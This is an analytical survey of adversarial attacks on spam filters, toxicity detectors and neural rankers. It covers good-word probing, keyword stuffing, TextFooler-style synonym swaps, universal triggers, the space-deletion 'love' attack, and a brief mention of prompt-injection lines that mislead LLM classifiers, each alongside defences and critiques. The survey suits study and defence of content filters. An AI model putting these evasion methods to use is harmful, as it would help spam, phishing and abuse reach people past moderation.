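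Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and the legitimate message reads "meeting agenda". After the attacker removes both words, the score is 0. Adding "now" (weight +0.2) and "cheap" (+0.6) raises the score to 0.8, so the message still passes. Adding "rates" (+0.3) raises it to 1.1, and the filter blocks the message. The attacker sees only that "now cheap" passed and "now cheap rates" did not.

The attacker then adds other words to "now cheap rates", one per probe. If "conference" has a weight of −0.2, the score falls to 0.9 and the message gets through, so "conference" must be a good word. The attacker can find any word with a weight of −0.1 or lower this way, and stops when the list of good words is long enough. The search took fewer than 5,000 probes on average, and in more than 60% of trials it found 100 good words in fewer than 1,000 probes.

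This list contains both weak and strong good words. To find the strongest, the attacker adds a good word and a bad word together to the message that is only just spam. The message gets through only if the good word outweighs the bad one, so each bad word divides the good words into a stronger and a weaker group. Repeating this with different bad words narrows the list down to the best ones, but it takes more than 60,000 probes.

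| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed (probes) | Maximum entropy: words needed (probes) |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, without probes | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The extra probes are more worthwhile against a larger target. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 probes reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but say that even 10,000 may be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

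The maximum entropy filter, the more accurate of the two, was slightly harder to fool by guessing but much easier to fool with probes. The average negative weight was about −0.02 in both filters, but the most negative weight was −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes. Disguising the median spam message would take two features weighted −0.63 or eight weighted −0.13. Probes let an attacker search for these extreme words, whereas guessing yields mostly words with middling weights.

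Lowd and Meek tried to make their maximum entropy filter harder to fool by training another one with a stronger penalty on large weights. Every attack then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the new filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. They expected an even stronger penalty to make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

### How close an attacker can get to the cheapest disguise

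Spammers want to change their messages as little as possible, because every change can weaken the sales pitch. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek asked how close an attacker who sees only the filter's labels can come to the smallest number of changes that would get a message past the filter. They counted adding, removing or disguising a word as one change.

The attacker begins with any message that gets through and treats it as a heavily changed version of the spam message. Two steps then bring it closer to the original:

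1. Undo any single change if the message still gets through without it.
2. Replace any two changes with one new change if the message still gets through.

When neither step is possible, the message has at most twice as many changes as the smallest disguise that would work. Suppose instead that a disguise with fewer than half as many changes exists. Together, its changes lower the score enough to pass the filter, so the strongest of them must lower it at least as much as the two weakest changes in the attacker's version combined. The attacker could then have replaced those two with that one, so a step was still possible.

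The number of probes grows only polynomially with the number of words, so the search is practical. Learning everything about the filter may be impractical. Lowd and Meek proved that, for a linear filter that only records whether each word is present, deciding whether a given word can ever change a label is NP-complete. No efficient general method is known for such problems, but an attacker can find a good disguise without solving this one.

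With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise took 23 changes to get past the Hotmail naive Bayes filter and 10 to get past the maximum entropy filter. Typical disguises were 14% to 17% larger than the minimum, and none was more than 50% larger. The median number of probes was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut the median number of probes to 25,000 and 10,000, and increased the median disguise only to 34 and 12 changes.

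These medians exclude runs in which the attacker never found two messages on opposite sides of the threshold. This happened in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, because the simulated attacker could change only the body of the email, and other features sometimes determined the label. Lowd and Meek thought a real attacker could usually get around this by starting with different messages.

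### Retraining the filter

Spammers can evade a defence that looks for lists of unrelated words by pasting in paragraphs from the web that are rich in good words. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, cite tests on about a million messages in which other researchers mixed spam with passages of legitimate mail. The accuracy of four filters fell from as much as 98% to between 50% and 75%.

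Another idea is to make the filter classify messages inconsistently, which would disrupt the search for good words. Lowd and Meek rejected this because an attacker can repeat each probe and take the majority result, while the filter's users would have to put up with its deliberate mistakes.

The only defence they found effective was frequent retraining. They used half of their 10,000 test messages for retraining and the other half for testing. To simulate an attack, they added random words from a list of 1,000 good words to each spam message until it got through, and gave up after 100 words. With the list of the first good words found, 62.5% of the spam that naive Bayes had blocked got through, as did 99.8% of the spam that maximum entropy had blocked. With the list of the strongest words, the figures were 87.2% and 99.9%.

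Lowd and Meek then added the attacked half to the training data, labelled correctly, and duplicated it so that the 5,000 new messages would not be outweighed by the 500,000 old ones. The retrained filters blocked about as much attacked spam as the original filters had blocked ordinary spam. In the worst case they blocked 0.15% less. They also did as well as before on spam without added words. These results may be somewhat inflated, because Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies that worked best on the test data.

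A larger caveat is that the attacker in this test keeps using the old word list after the filter has changed. A real spammer could probe the retrained filter and find a new list. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than this process. Their own results make that assumption look weak, since a spammer needs only a few thousand probes to find a useful list, while the filter's owner has to wait for users to label enough of the new spam.

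Jorgensen and colleagues added ten good words to half of the spam in their training data, and several filters then caught about 30% more of the spam in a heavily attacked test set. When they added 30 words instead, the filters learned to treat good words as signs of spam, so adding them made a message easier to catch. They point out that this training works only if the spammer's next messages contain the same good words as the training data.

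### One word repeated a thousand times

The Hotmail filters only recorded whether a word was present, so a spammer gained nothing by repeating it. POPFile counted every occurrence, because its developers considered a word that appears ten times to be more important than one that appears once. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) showed in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* that this choice allowed a kind of keyword stuffing.

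An experiment used a pharmacy advertisement that POPFile rated as spam with a probability of 0.9998. The experimenters picked the word "one" at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words and pasted it into the message 1,000 times. The word was almost neutral in POPFile's records, with a probability of 0.536 for legitimate mail and 0.464 for spam.

Each copy of the word therefore lowered the log odds of spam by log(0.536/0.464), or about 0.143. The original message had log odds of log(0.99983/0.00017), or about 8.67, so 61 copies would have cancelled them. A thousand copies lowered the log odds by 143, and POPFile calculated the probability of spam as about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹. Like a ranker that uses plain word counts, POPFile did not limit how much one word could contribute.

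The attack also gets around Graham's argument that good words are personal. Of the 100 most common words that POPFile didn't already ignore, between 50% and 80% leaned towards legitimate mail in the records of long-time users. A spammer who picked one of the 100 at random would get through 50% to 80% of the time, while POPFile normally missed less than 1% of spam.

Users who marked these messages as spam made their filters worse. When a user marks a message that repeats "one" 1,000 times as spam, POPFile adds 1,000 to its count of "one" in spam. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three spam messages that repeated "thanks", "next" and "end" 1,000 times each, and marked all three as spam when they got through. POPFile then blocked a friendly note from an acquaintance that used those words. Retraining, which protects a filter from good words, had turned the evasion attack into a poisoning attack.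 The researchers had chosen the three words to match this note, but a spammer who sent hundreds of such messages could use the same words by chance.

They suggest that POPFile could ignore a longer list of common words, ignore any word whose probability is close to 0.5, or cap the number of times a word counts in one message. The cap works much like saturation in BM25 and has a similar weakness. With a cap of ten, the word "one" could lower the log odds by only 1.4, far short of the 8.67 required, but seven words with the same effect, repeated ten times each, would be enough.

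### Training the filter to expect an attack

Retraining reacts to attacks that have already happened. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, tried to prepare the filter in advance by treating spam filtering as a game. The spammer gains something from each message that gets through and pays for each change. If the cheapest set of changes that beats the filter costs less than the gain, the spammer makes those changes, and otherwise sends the message as it is. A filter that knows the gain and the costs can work out what the spammer will do and correct for it:

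P(x′|spam after the attack) = the sum of P(x|spam) over every message x that the spammer would turn into x′

When a message looks legitimate, the filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have disguised to produce it. If those originals are common enough in spam, the filter blocks the message.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the corrected filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the corrected filter missed 164 and the ordinary one missed 408.

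The near-perfect recovery depends on a very predictable spammer. The filter is built with knowledge of the spammer's costs, and the spammer knows the filter's costs and original weights but does not suspect that the filter has changed. The spammer also always picks the minimum-cost disguise, in which removing any added word would cause the message to be classified as spam again. The filter corrects only for messages with this property, so a spammer could escape the correction by adding several more words than necessary.

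Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with each side learning from the previous round, and it never settled into a stable outcome. The spammer used the best good words until the filter learned that they appeared in spam, then switched to others. Once the old words had disappeared from spam, the filter again learned to treat them as signs of legitimate mail, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, though in every round it did better than a naive Bayes filter without the correction. A mail provider that retrains only on recent messages could run into the same cycle.

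### Spreading the weight over more words

The maximum entropy filter was easy to fool with probes because a few words had very large weights. One way to avoid this is to train a filter that still works when its most useful words are missing. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, assumed that an opponent could delete any K features from each message. Their training method minimises the usual penalty on large weights plus this loss for each training message:

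max(0, 1 − y · score + s)

Here y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and s is the sum of the K largest contributions to the correct answer. The loss is zero only if the message would still be classified correctly, with a margin of at least 1, after losing its K most helpful words.

Suppose five words bring a spam message's score to 4. If one of them contributes 3 and the others 0.25 each, deleting the strongest leaves a score of 1. If each contributes 0.8, deleting one leaves 3.2. Training a filter to withstand deletions therefore favours relying a little on each of many words.

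Globerson and Roweis's method needs more computation than an ordinary support vector machine, the linear classifier they used for comparison. The number of unknowns is roughly the number of messages multiplied by the number of features, rather than the two added together. With 1,000 messages and 1,000 features, that means about a million unknowns instead of 2,000. They considered problems of this size feasible, but the Hotmail filters had 500,000 messages and 290,000 features.

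The spam experiments were small, with 50 training messages and at most 185 features. On a public set of emails, the new method made fewer errors than the support vector machine even when no words were missing, possibly because the support vector machine overfitted the few examples. On mail from one author's inbox, the new method was better with up to 20 features deleted, but neither method was useful beyond that.

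Deleting features is a different attack from adding good words. It resembles misspelling a word, as in "m0rtgage", so that the filter no longer recognises it. Training against deletion may help indirectly against good words by making the filter less dependent on a few strong ones, but it does not prepare the filter for words that the spammer adds.

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, pursued even weights more directly. The more evenly a filter distributes its weight, the more words an attacker has to change. On Lowd and Meek's scale, if no word had a weight below −0.05, a spammer would have to add at least 20 words to disguise the median spam message, no matter how many probes they used to find those words. But some words are much better evidence than others, and a filter that has to give them less weight may make more mistakes on ordinary mail.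 Spreading weight evenly is also not the best defense against every attacker. According to *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016), the right penalty on a linear classifier's weights depends on the kind of attack.

### Splitting messages into segments

Good words work because a linear filter adds everything up, so enough innocent text can cancel any amount of spam. Jorgensen and colleagues changed this step. Their filter splits each message into segments, estimates the probability pⱼ that each segment is spam, and combines the estimates:

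P(message is spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

One spammy segment is enough for the filter to classify the whole message as spam. If the sales pitch has a spam probability of 0.9 and the padding 0.01, the combined probability is 0.901. Adding more padding barely changes this, as long as the padding stays in a separate segment from the sales pitch.

The simplest way to split a message is to cut it in half, since spammers usually put their good words at the beginning or the end. The best method, split-term, ignores position and sorts the words into spammy, neutral and innocent groups by how often each occurs in spam and legitimate training mail. Added good words then go into the innocent group and leave the spammy group unchanged.

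They tested the method on 36,674 emails in chronological order, training on each batch and testing on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam messages in each test batch. The table gives recall, the share of spam caught, with thresholds set so that 90% of the blocked messages were spam.

| Filter | Recall without attack | Recall with 500 good words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |
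| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Logistic regression (maximum entropy) | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Split in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Split-term | 0.963 | 0.927 |

The attack padded only half of the spam, so a recall of 0.5 means that almost every padded message got through. Split-term caught most of the padded messages without having seen an attack in training. When there was no attack, however, it missed 3.7% of spam, compared with 1.4% for ordinary logistic regression.

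Splitting messages in half was easy to defeat. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the good words through the message instead of adding them at the end, recall dropped from 0.673 to 0.506. Position also mattered for a filter that classified messages by how well they compressed. By default, it read only the first 2,500 bytes of each message, which cut off some of the added words. When it read 10,000 bytes, its recall under attack fell to 0.627.

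Scattering the good words did not affect split-term, but an attacker who knew more about the filter could weaken it. The good words in the main test came from the whole email collection, and only about 10% of them were among the 500 words that the filters used. In a harsher test, the attacker knew the training data and those 500 words, and added every useful good word to every spam message. Recall fell to 0.057 for logistic regression and 0.743 for split-term, and more than a fifth of the messages that split-term blocked were legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

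They also tried a logistic regression filter that used only spammy words. Padding spam with innocent words had no effect on it, but it never caught more than 72% of spam, even without an attack.

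## Word edits against neural text classifiers, 2017 to 2026

The spam filters of the 2000s gave each word a fixed weight. A neural network combines each word with the words around it, so "free" can be a sign of spam in "free pills" but mean little in "are you free on Tuesday?" Google's language model BERT, released in 2018, learned general patterns of English from a large body of text before developers fine-tuned it (trained it further) for a particular task. It seemed reasonable to hope that such a classifier would classify each message as a whole, and that no single word would matter much.

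Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, trained four hate-speech detectors on the same data. Two only counted short sequences of characters, and the other two were neural networks that process words in order. On Wikipedia comments, all four had F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.87. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the hate speech and flags little else.) Their scores were similarly close on three sets of tweets, which suggested that the networks had learned little more than which short phrases go with which label.

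### Finding influential words without a weight table

A neural network has no table of word weights for an attacker to look up, but an attacker with white-box access can calculate something similar for one text at a time. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the loss J, a number that rises as the classifier moves away from the correct label. One pass backwards through the network gives the derivative of J for every character that could stand at each position. The estimated effect of replacing character a with character b is then:

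change in loss ≈ ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

HotFlip uses derivatives of the classifier's loss to estimate the effect of swapping one letter for another. If the derivative for the last letter of "mood" is 0.1 for "d" and 0.9 for "P", changing the word to "mooP" should raise the loss by about 0.8. HotFlip compares all possible swaps this way, makes the most promising ones, and recalculates. In a linear filter, the derivatives of the score would be the feature weights, but in a neural network they give only approximate effects for the current text.

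In one HotFlip example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the Soweto township switched a classifier's label from World news (57% confidence) to Science/Technology (95%). When HotFlip could change up to 10% of a story's characters, the classifier chose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. People's median accuracy at sorting the stories by topic was only slightly lower for the edited versions (85.7%) than for the originals (87.5%).

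*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which needs only black-box access to a classifier that returns a score with each label. One of its test sentences came from a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Suppose the classifier gives this sentence a 0.95 probability of being negative (the probabilities here are invented).

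1. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the score falls. Without "contrived" the score is 0.70, so that word has an importance of 0.25. Deleting "situations" or "totally" has a smaller effect. TextFooler ignores words such as "the" and "in".
2. Starting with "contrived", it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and keeps those that are the same part of speech. It puts each into the sentence and uses a separate language model to reject versions whose meaning has moved too far.
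3. It submits the remaining versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, TextFooler picks the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the word that lowers the score most, perhaps "engineered" at 0.80, and moves on to the next most important word.

The final version had "impossibly engineered circumstances" and characters "fully estranged from reality", and the classifier labelled it positive.

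Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of five collections. The results for BERT were:

| Task | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Probes per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
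| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

In a control experiment, TextFooler replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, and BERT's accuracy was 68.3% on the one-sentence reviews and 80.8% on news topics. Most of the damage therefore came from finding the few words the label depended on. Larger models of the same period were no safer. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that TextFooler cut the accuracy of a classifier based on GPT-2 XL from 78.8% to 16.8%.

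The fake-news figure covers both directions of attack. TextFooler easily made real articles look fake, but it was much harder to make fake articles look real, which is what a publisher of fake news would want. The method also has to search for new edits for every text, and those edits often work only on the model they were made for. Other classifiers still correctly labeled between 75% and 90% of the edited full-length film reviews.

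### Word lists that work on any text

A spammer can reuse a list of good words across messages without a new search for each one. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a similar attack on neural classifiers, a short sequence of words that pushes any text towards a chosen label. They put "the the the" in front of a batch of positive film reviews, calculated the derivatives as in HotFlip, and averaged them over the batch. They then replaced these words with the ones they estimated would most increase the probability of "negative", and repeated the process with new batches. They banned words that express an opinion, because adding a word like "awful" and getting a "negative" label would not show a flaw in the classifier.

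The search produced the phrase "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding it to the start of positive reviews lowered a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word lowered accuracy to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

An attacker needs white-box access to some model to find a trigger, but needs no access to use it, even against a different model. Wallace and colleagues tested this on natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They searched for triggers on two models and tried them on a third. For pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, adding "nobody" to the second sentence cut the third model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5%.

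*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules easily catch nonsense triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes". *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already presented triggers that looked natural to human readers.

Gröndahl and colleagues did not need to search for effective edits. They added 10 to 50 random words to the end of each hateful post, drawing the words either from a list of common English words or from the ordinary posts in the training data. In a separate test, they deleted all the spaces. The table gives F1 for the hate class.

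| Detector and training data | No attack | Common words added | Words from ordinary posts added | Spaces deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression (Wikipedia) | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Characters, simple neural network (Wikipedia) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Words, CNN+GRU network (general hate tweets) | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Words, CNN+GRU network (racist and sexist tweets) | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
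| Words, CNN+GRU network (tweets on refugees and Muslims) | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Words, LSTM network (racist and sexist tweets) | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Words, logistic regression (hateful, offensive or neither) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

Added words hurt both kinds of detector, and the effect on word models varied widely with the model and its training data. The last detector in the table barely changed because most of its training data belonged to a separate class for posts that are offensive but not hateful. Innocuous words are poor evidence that a post is offensive, so adding them did not cause the detector to classify hateful posts as merely offensive.

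Deleting spaces produced a much clearer difference between word models and character models. A word model processes a post without spaces as one unknown word. A character model can still use most of the sequences it has learned, losing only those that include a space.

The attack in the paper's title combines the two methods by deleting the spaces and adding the word "love". F1 fell to 0.01 or less for every word model, and to 0.52 and 0.55 for the character models. Deleting the spaces alone had already lowered the character models to 0.54 and 0.56, so adding "love" had very little effect on them. On Perspective, Google's commercial toxicity scorer, the combined attack lowered the scores of nine insulting sentences from between 0.88 and 0.99 to between 0.15 and 0.37. Perspective considers comments that score below 0.40 unlikely to be toxic.

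### Training data in which single words predict the label

Neural classifiers can use context, but they don't always learn to. If one word predicts the label in most training examples, a model can reduce its training errors by relying on that word, which researchers call shortcut learning. The usual accuracy test doesn't reveal this because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so the shortcut works on them too.

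Wallace and colleagues showed that their triggers for language inference were shortcuts of this kind. For each word in the training data they calculated its pointwise mutual information with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [P(word, label) / (P(word) · P(label))]

This measure compares how often a word occurs with a label to how often it would if the two were unrelated, which makes it close to a naive Bayes weight. "Nobody" had the highest value for contradiction. Words picked from this ranking, which requires only word counts and no gradient search, worked almost as well as the triggers. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy to between 1% and 4% on pairs where that sentence followed from the first.

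Triggers seldom pushed the models towards the answer "follows". Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models use another shortcut here, giving that answer when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase the overlap. Word counts don't fully explain the results in reading comprehension, where a model has to pick out the answer to a question. Triggers made from high-PMI words were only slightly better there than inserting the attacker's answer by itself.

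Shortcuts also show up when a classifier is tested on data from other sources. A detector that Gröndahl and colleagues trained on racist and sexist tweets had an F1 of 0.83 on similar tweets, but between 0.14 and 0.44 on the three other collections. Part of this drop is due to different definitions of hate speech, so swear words are a clearer example of a shortcut. Perspective gave "You are great" a toxicity score of 0.03, and 0.82 once the compliment contained a swear word.

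In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for the parts of BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, that make toxicity classifiers vulnerable to attacks. Attacks had reduced the classifiers' accuracy to near zero. Both models contain many attention heads, components that pass information between words. In RoBERTa trained on one set of online comments, switching off a single head raised accuracy on attacked texts by up to 70.4 percentage points and lowered it on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points. On a second dataset, the vulnerability was spread over more of the network, and training on additional examples worked better.

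### Whether edited texts keep their meaning

An edit counts as an evasion only if the text's original label is still correct. If an attacker changes "a good film" to "a bad film", the classifier is right to change its answer. Critics of the published success rates argue that many edits change the meaning in subtler ways or read so badly that they would fool nobody.

Attack success rates depend on which words researchers accept as synonyms. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only one or two replacements, each very close in meaning to the original word, and fooled a film-review classifier on just 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. TextFooler has looser limits, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some of its replacements are poor. In one sentence about a man who "shows" the ransom money, it changed the verb to "testify".

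In their own human check of 100 film-review sentences, two judges gave the edited and original versions the same label 92% of the time, and rated the grammar of the edited versions 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. But *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which compared several attacks, found that the edited language was often unnatural and the original label often no longer fitted.

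Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran the largest test, reported in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). They asked 378 people to judge reviews edited by nine word-replacement attacks. All the edits had fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

| Reviews | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer had altered the text | Clarity (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 |
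| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.60 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that readers gave 28% of the edited texts the wrong label. But readers also mislabelled 11% of the unedited reviews, so the edits account for only about 17 percentage points. Readers labelled reviews edited by the BAE attack little better than by guessing, while those edited by the TextFooler attack were not significantly harder to label than the originals. If 14% of TextFooler's successful edits are discarded as invalid, the attack still lowers BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews from 86% to about 22%, compared with 11.5% when all successful edits count.

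There is better evidence for the complaint that edited texts read badly. Readers were suspicious of most of TextFooler's reviews, and more so when more words had been changed. They knew from the questionnaire that a program might have altered the text, which probably made them more suspicious than someone reading email, but they were far less suspicious of the originals under the same conditions.

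How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A phishing email in awkward English may get past the filter but fail to fool the recipient, whereas someone sending abuse only needs the victim to understand it. The objection also applies mainly to attacks that replace words. Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test padding or triggers, which leave the original message intact.

### Classifiers built on large language models

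More recent tests of spam, toxicity and topic classifiers give mixed results, partly because some use fixed edits and others search for edits that work. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) repeated the good-word attack on filters based on GPT-2 and BERT. They found 11 good words, including several names from inside the energy company Enron such as "kaminski" and "enrononline", by attacking a linear filter trained on Enron email. They added all 11 to spam messages at different positions.

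| Position of the good words | Spam missed by GPT-2 | Spam missed by BERT |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Beginning | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 34.5% |
| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 13.1% |
| End | 5.4% | 2.8% |

Both filters processed only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message, which is a simpler explanation for the pattern than Tang and Li's, that language models use earlier words as context for later ones. Rare names break up into several tokens, so names at the beginning probably pushed most of the sales pitch past the limit, and names at the end usually fell past it themselves. The 100% figure therefore reflects the 32-token limit more than the behavior of language models. The results in between are better evidence that good words still work, though the limit may have affected those as well.

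Much larger models withstood simple edits. In *SpaLLM-Guard*, Salman and Basta (2025) edited 300 spam text messages by misspelling, splitting or replacing typical spam words, or by inserting invisible characters. Without special training, GPT-4 caught 98.7% of the original messages and between 98.7% and 99.7% of the edited ones. Llama-2 and Mixtral also held up well, but DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 89.3% to as low as 81.6%. In an earlier study they cite, older classifiers lost more than 40% of their accuracy under the same edits.

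This test was easy for the models in two ways. The edits were fixed in advance, without searching for the words that mattered to each model, and a misspelling such as "pr1ze" may make a message look more like spam. The test also included only spam, so a model that flags nearly everything would look robust. In the main experiment, the largest Llama-2 model wrongly flagged 53% of legitimate messages. GPT-4 flagged hardly any legitimate messages, but it caught only 86% of spam in that experiment, which suggests that the 300 messages in this test were unusually easy. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) reports a similar null result for DistilBERT, whose spam scores mostly stayed high after mild substitutions and the addition of a short harmless phrase.

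Larger models seem to better resist attacks that search for weaknesses. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that they were generally harder to attack in tests that included spam and film-review classifiers. But large models can still be deceived. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) used language models to rewrite texts while staying close to the original meaning, and the rewrites deceived GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B in tasks that included spam and toxicity detection.

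Detectors still rely on shortcuts such as tone. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026), every detector tested became less accurate when language models rewrote news articles in a different tone. Fine-tuned detectors started out more accurate than large models that were only prompted, but they lost more accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, the most robust model in the comparison, was more likely to classify an article as real if its tone was neutral. An author can therefore make a false story more likely to be classified as real by writing it in a neutral tone, which human readers would not find odd.

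The large models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may overstate how easily word edits fool the best models of 2026. Unlike BERT, classifiers that work from a prompt can also be misled by a line in the article claiming that editors have already verified its category. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) reports that a model's confidence is not a dependable defence against such lines.

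## Optimised edits against neural rankers, 2020 to 2026

Around 2020, researchers began adapting the word edits used against classifiers to search ranking, where an edit has to move a page above its competitors rather than just change a label. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies from 2020. Raval and Verma lowered a document's rank by changing individual words. Goren and colleagues raised documents' ranks by replacing one passage with another, though they attacked an older kind of ranker that combines hand-designed features.

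### Near-synonyms chosen with a surrogate

In PRADA, the attacker tries to raise one document for one search query by replacing some of its words with near-synonyms, and sees only the order of the results. That order is a poor guide for choosing edits. If a page needs another 0.5 points to pass the next competitor, an edit worth 0.4 leaves it in the same place as an edit worth nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore minimise a sum over all the competitors in the list:

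loss = the sum over every competitor d′ of max(0, β − s(q, d + p) + s(q, d′))

Here, s is the score from a surrogate model, q is the search query, d + p is the edited document, and β is a margin, usually 1. Suppose the document scores 2.0 and its three competitors score 3.0, 2.5 and 0.5. The competitors add 2.0, 1.5 and 0 to the loss, for a total of 3.5. An edit that raises the document's score to 2.4 still leaves it in third place, but the loss falls to 2.7, so the attacker can tell that the edit helped.

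The attacker may change only a fixed number of words, and the edited document has to stay close to the original in meaning. Within these limits, PRADA works in four steps:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate on the target's result lists. It starts out as an ordinary BERT model and learns to score the top document in each list above the other 99.
2. The attacker calculates how strongly the loss depends on each word of the document, using the surrogate's derivatives. The most influential words become candidates for replacement, up to 50 in a full document or 20 in a short passage.
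3. Inside the surrogate, each word is a list of numbers. The attacker shifts the numbers for the chosen words in the direction that lowers the loss. The shifted numbers seldom match any real word.
4. For each chosen word, the attacker picks the near-synonym closest to the shifted numbers, puts it into the document and checks the new rank on the target. The replacement stays only if the document has risen.

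One of the target pages answered a question about Japan's system of government. PRADA changed "today" to "currently" and "useful" to "helpful", among other edits, and the page rose from 60th to 35th. Some of the edits damaged the grammar, such as changing "did japan have" to "did japan has".

Wu and colleagues tested PRADA on two MS MARCO collections, one of full web documents averaging 1,129 words and one of passages averaging 58 words. In each collection, they attacked nine documents for each of 200 search queries, with starting ranks between 11 and 100. They compared PRADA with two old spamming techniques, repeating the search words and phrase stitching.

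| Method | Full documents that rose | Words changed | Passages that rose | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 96.7% | 4.0% | 91.4% | 7.8% |
| Repeating the search words | 93.1% | 12.8% | 99.5% | 24.0% |
| Stitching in text from higher-ranked pages | 70.9% | 12.9% | 59.9% | 24.3% |

Keyword stuffing still worked on a BERT ranker, and on passages it worked better than PRADA, but people usually noticed it. Three judges thought 88% of the original documents were unaltered, compared with 85% of PRADA's versions and 6% of the stuffed ones.

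The success rates look more impressive than they are, because a rise of a single place counts as a success. The experiments also suggest that trial and error on the target matters more than the calculations in step 3. When Wu and colleagues shifted the numbers at random, the success rate on full documents fell only to 94.7%. It fell to 39.6% when they dropped step 4 and used the words nearest to the shifted numbers, although this version also removed the restriction to synonyms.

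### A few tokens at the start of a page

Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, dropped the requirement that the edits look natural and asked how few tokens it takes to change a document's rank. They had white-box access to two BERT rankers, one trained on MS MARCO passages and one on ClueWeb09 web pages. They adapted HotFlip to search for tokens that would most raise a document's score, either for a single query or on average across a set of queries. The multi-query tokens are much like the universal triggers for classifiers. They also ran both searches in reverse, to push good documents down.

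Three tokens at the start of an MS MARCO passage lifted it, on average, from the lower half of a 100-item list into the top three. Three tokens could also push a passage from the upper half down to rank 94 or below. ClueWeb09 pages are longer and needed more tokens. One token moved a page by 46 places on average and five moved it by about 80, with each further token having a smaller effect. Tokens that worked for a set of queries had smaller effects than tokens chosen for one query.

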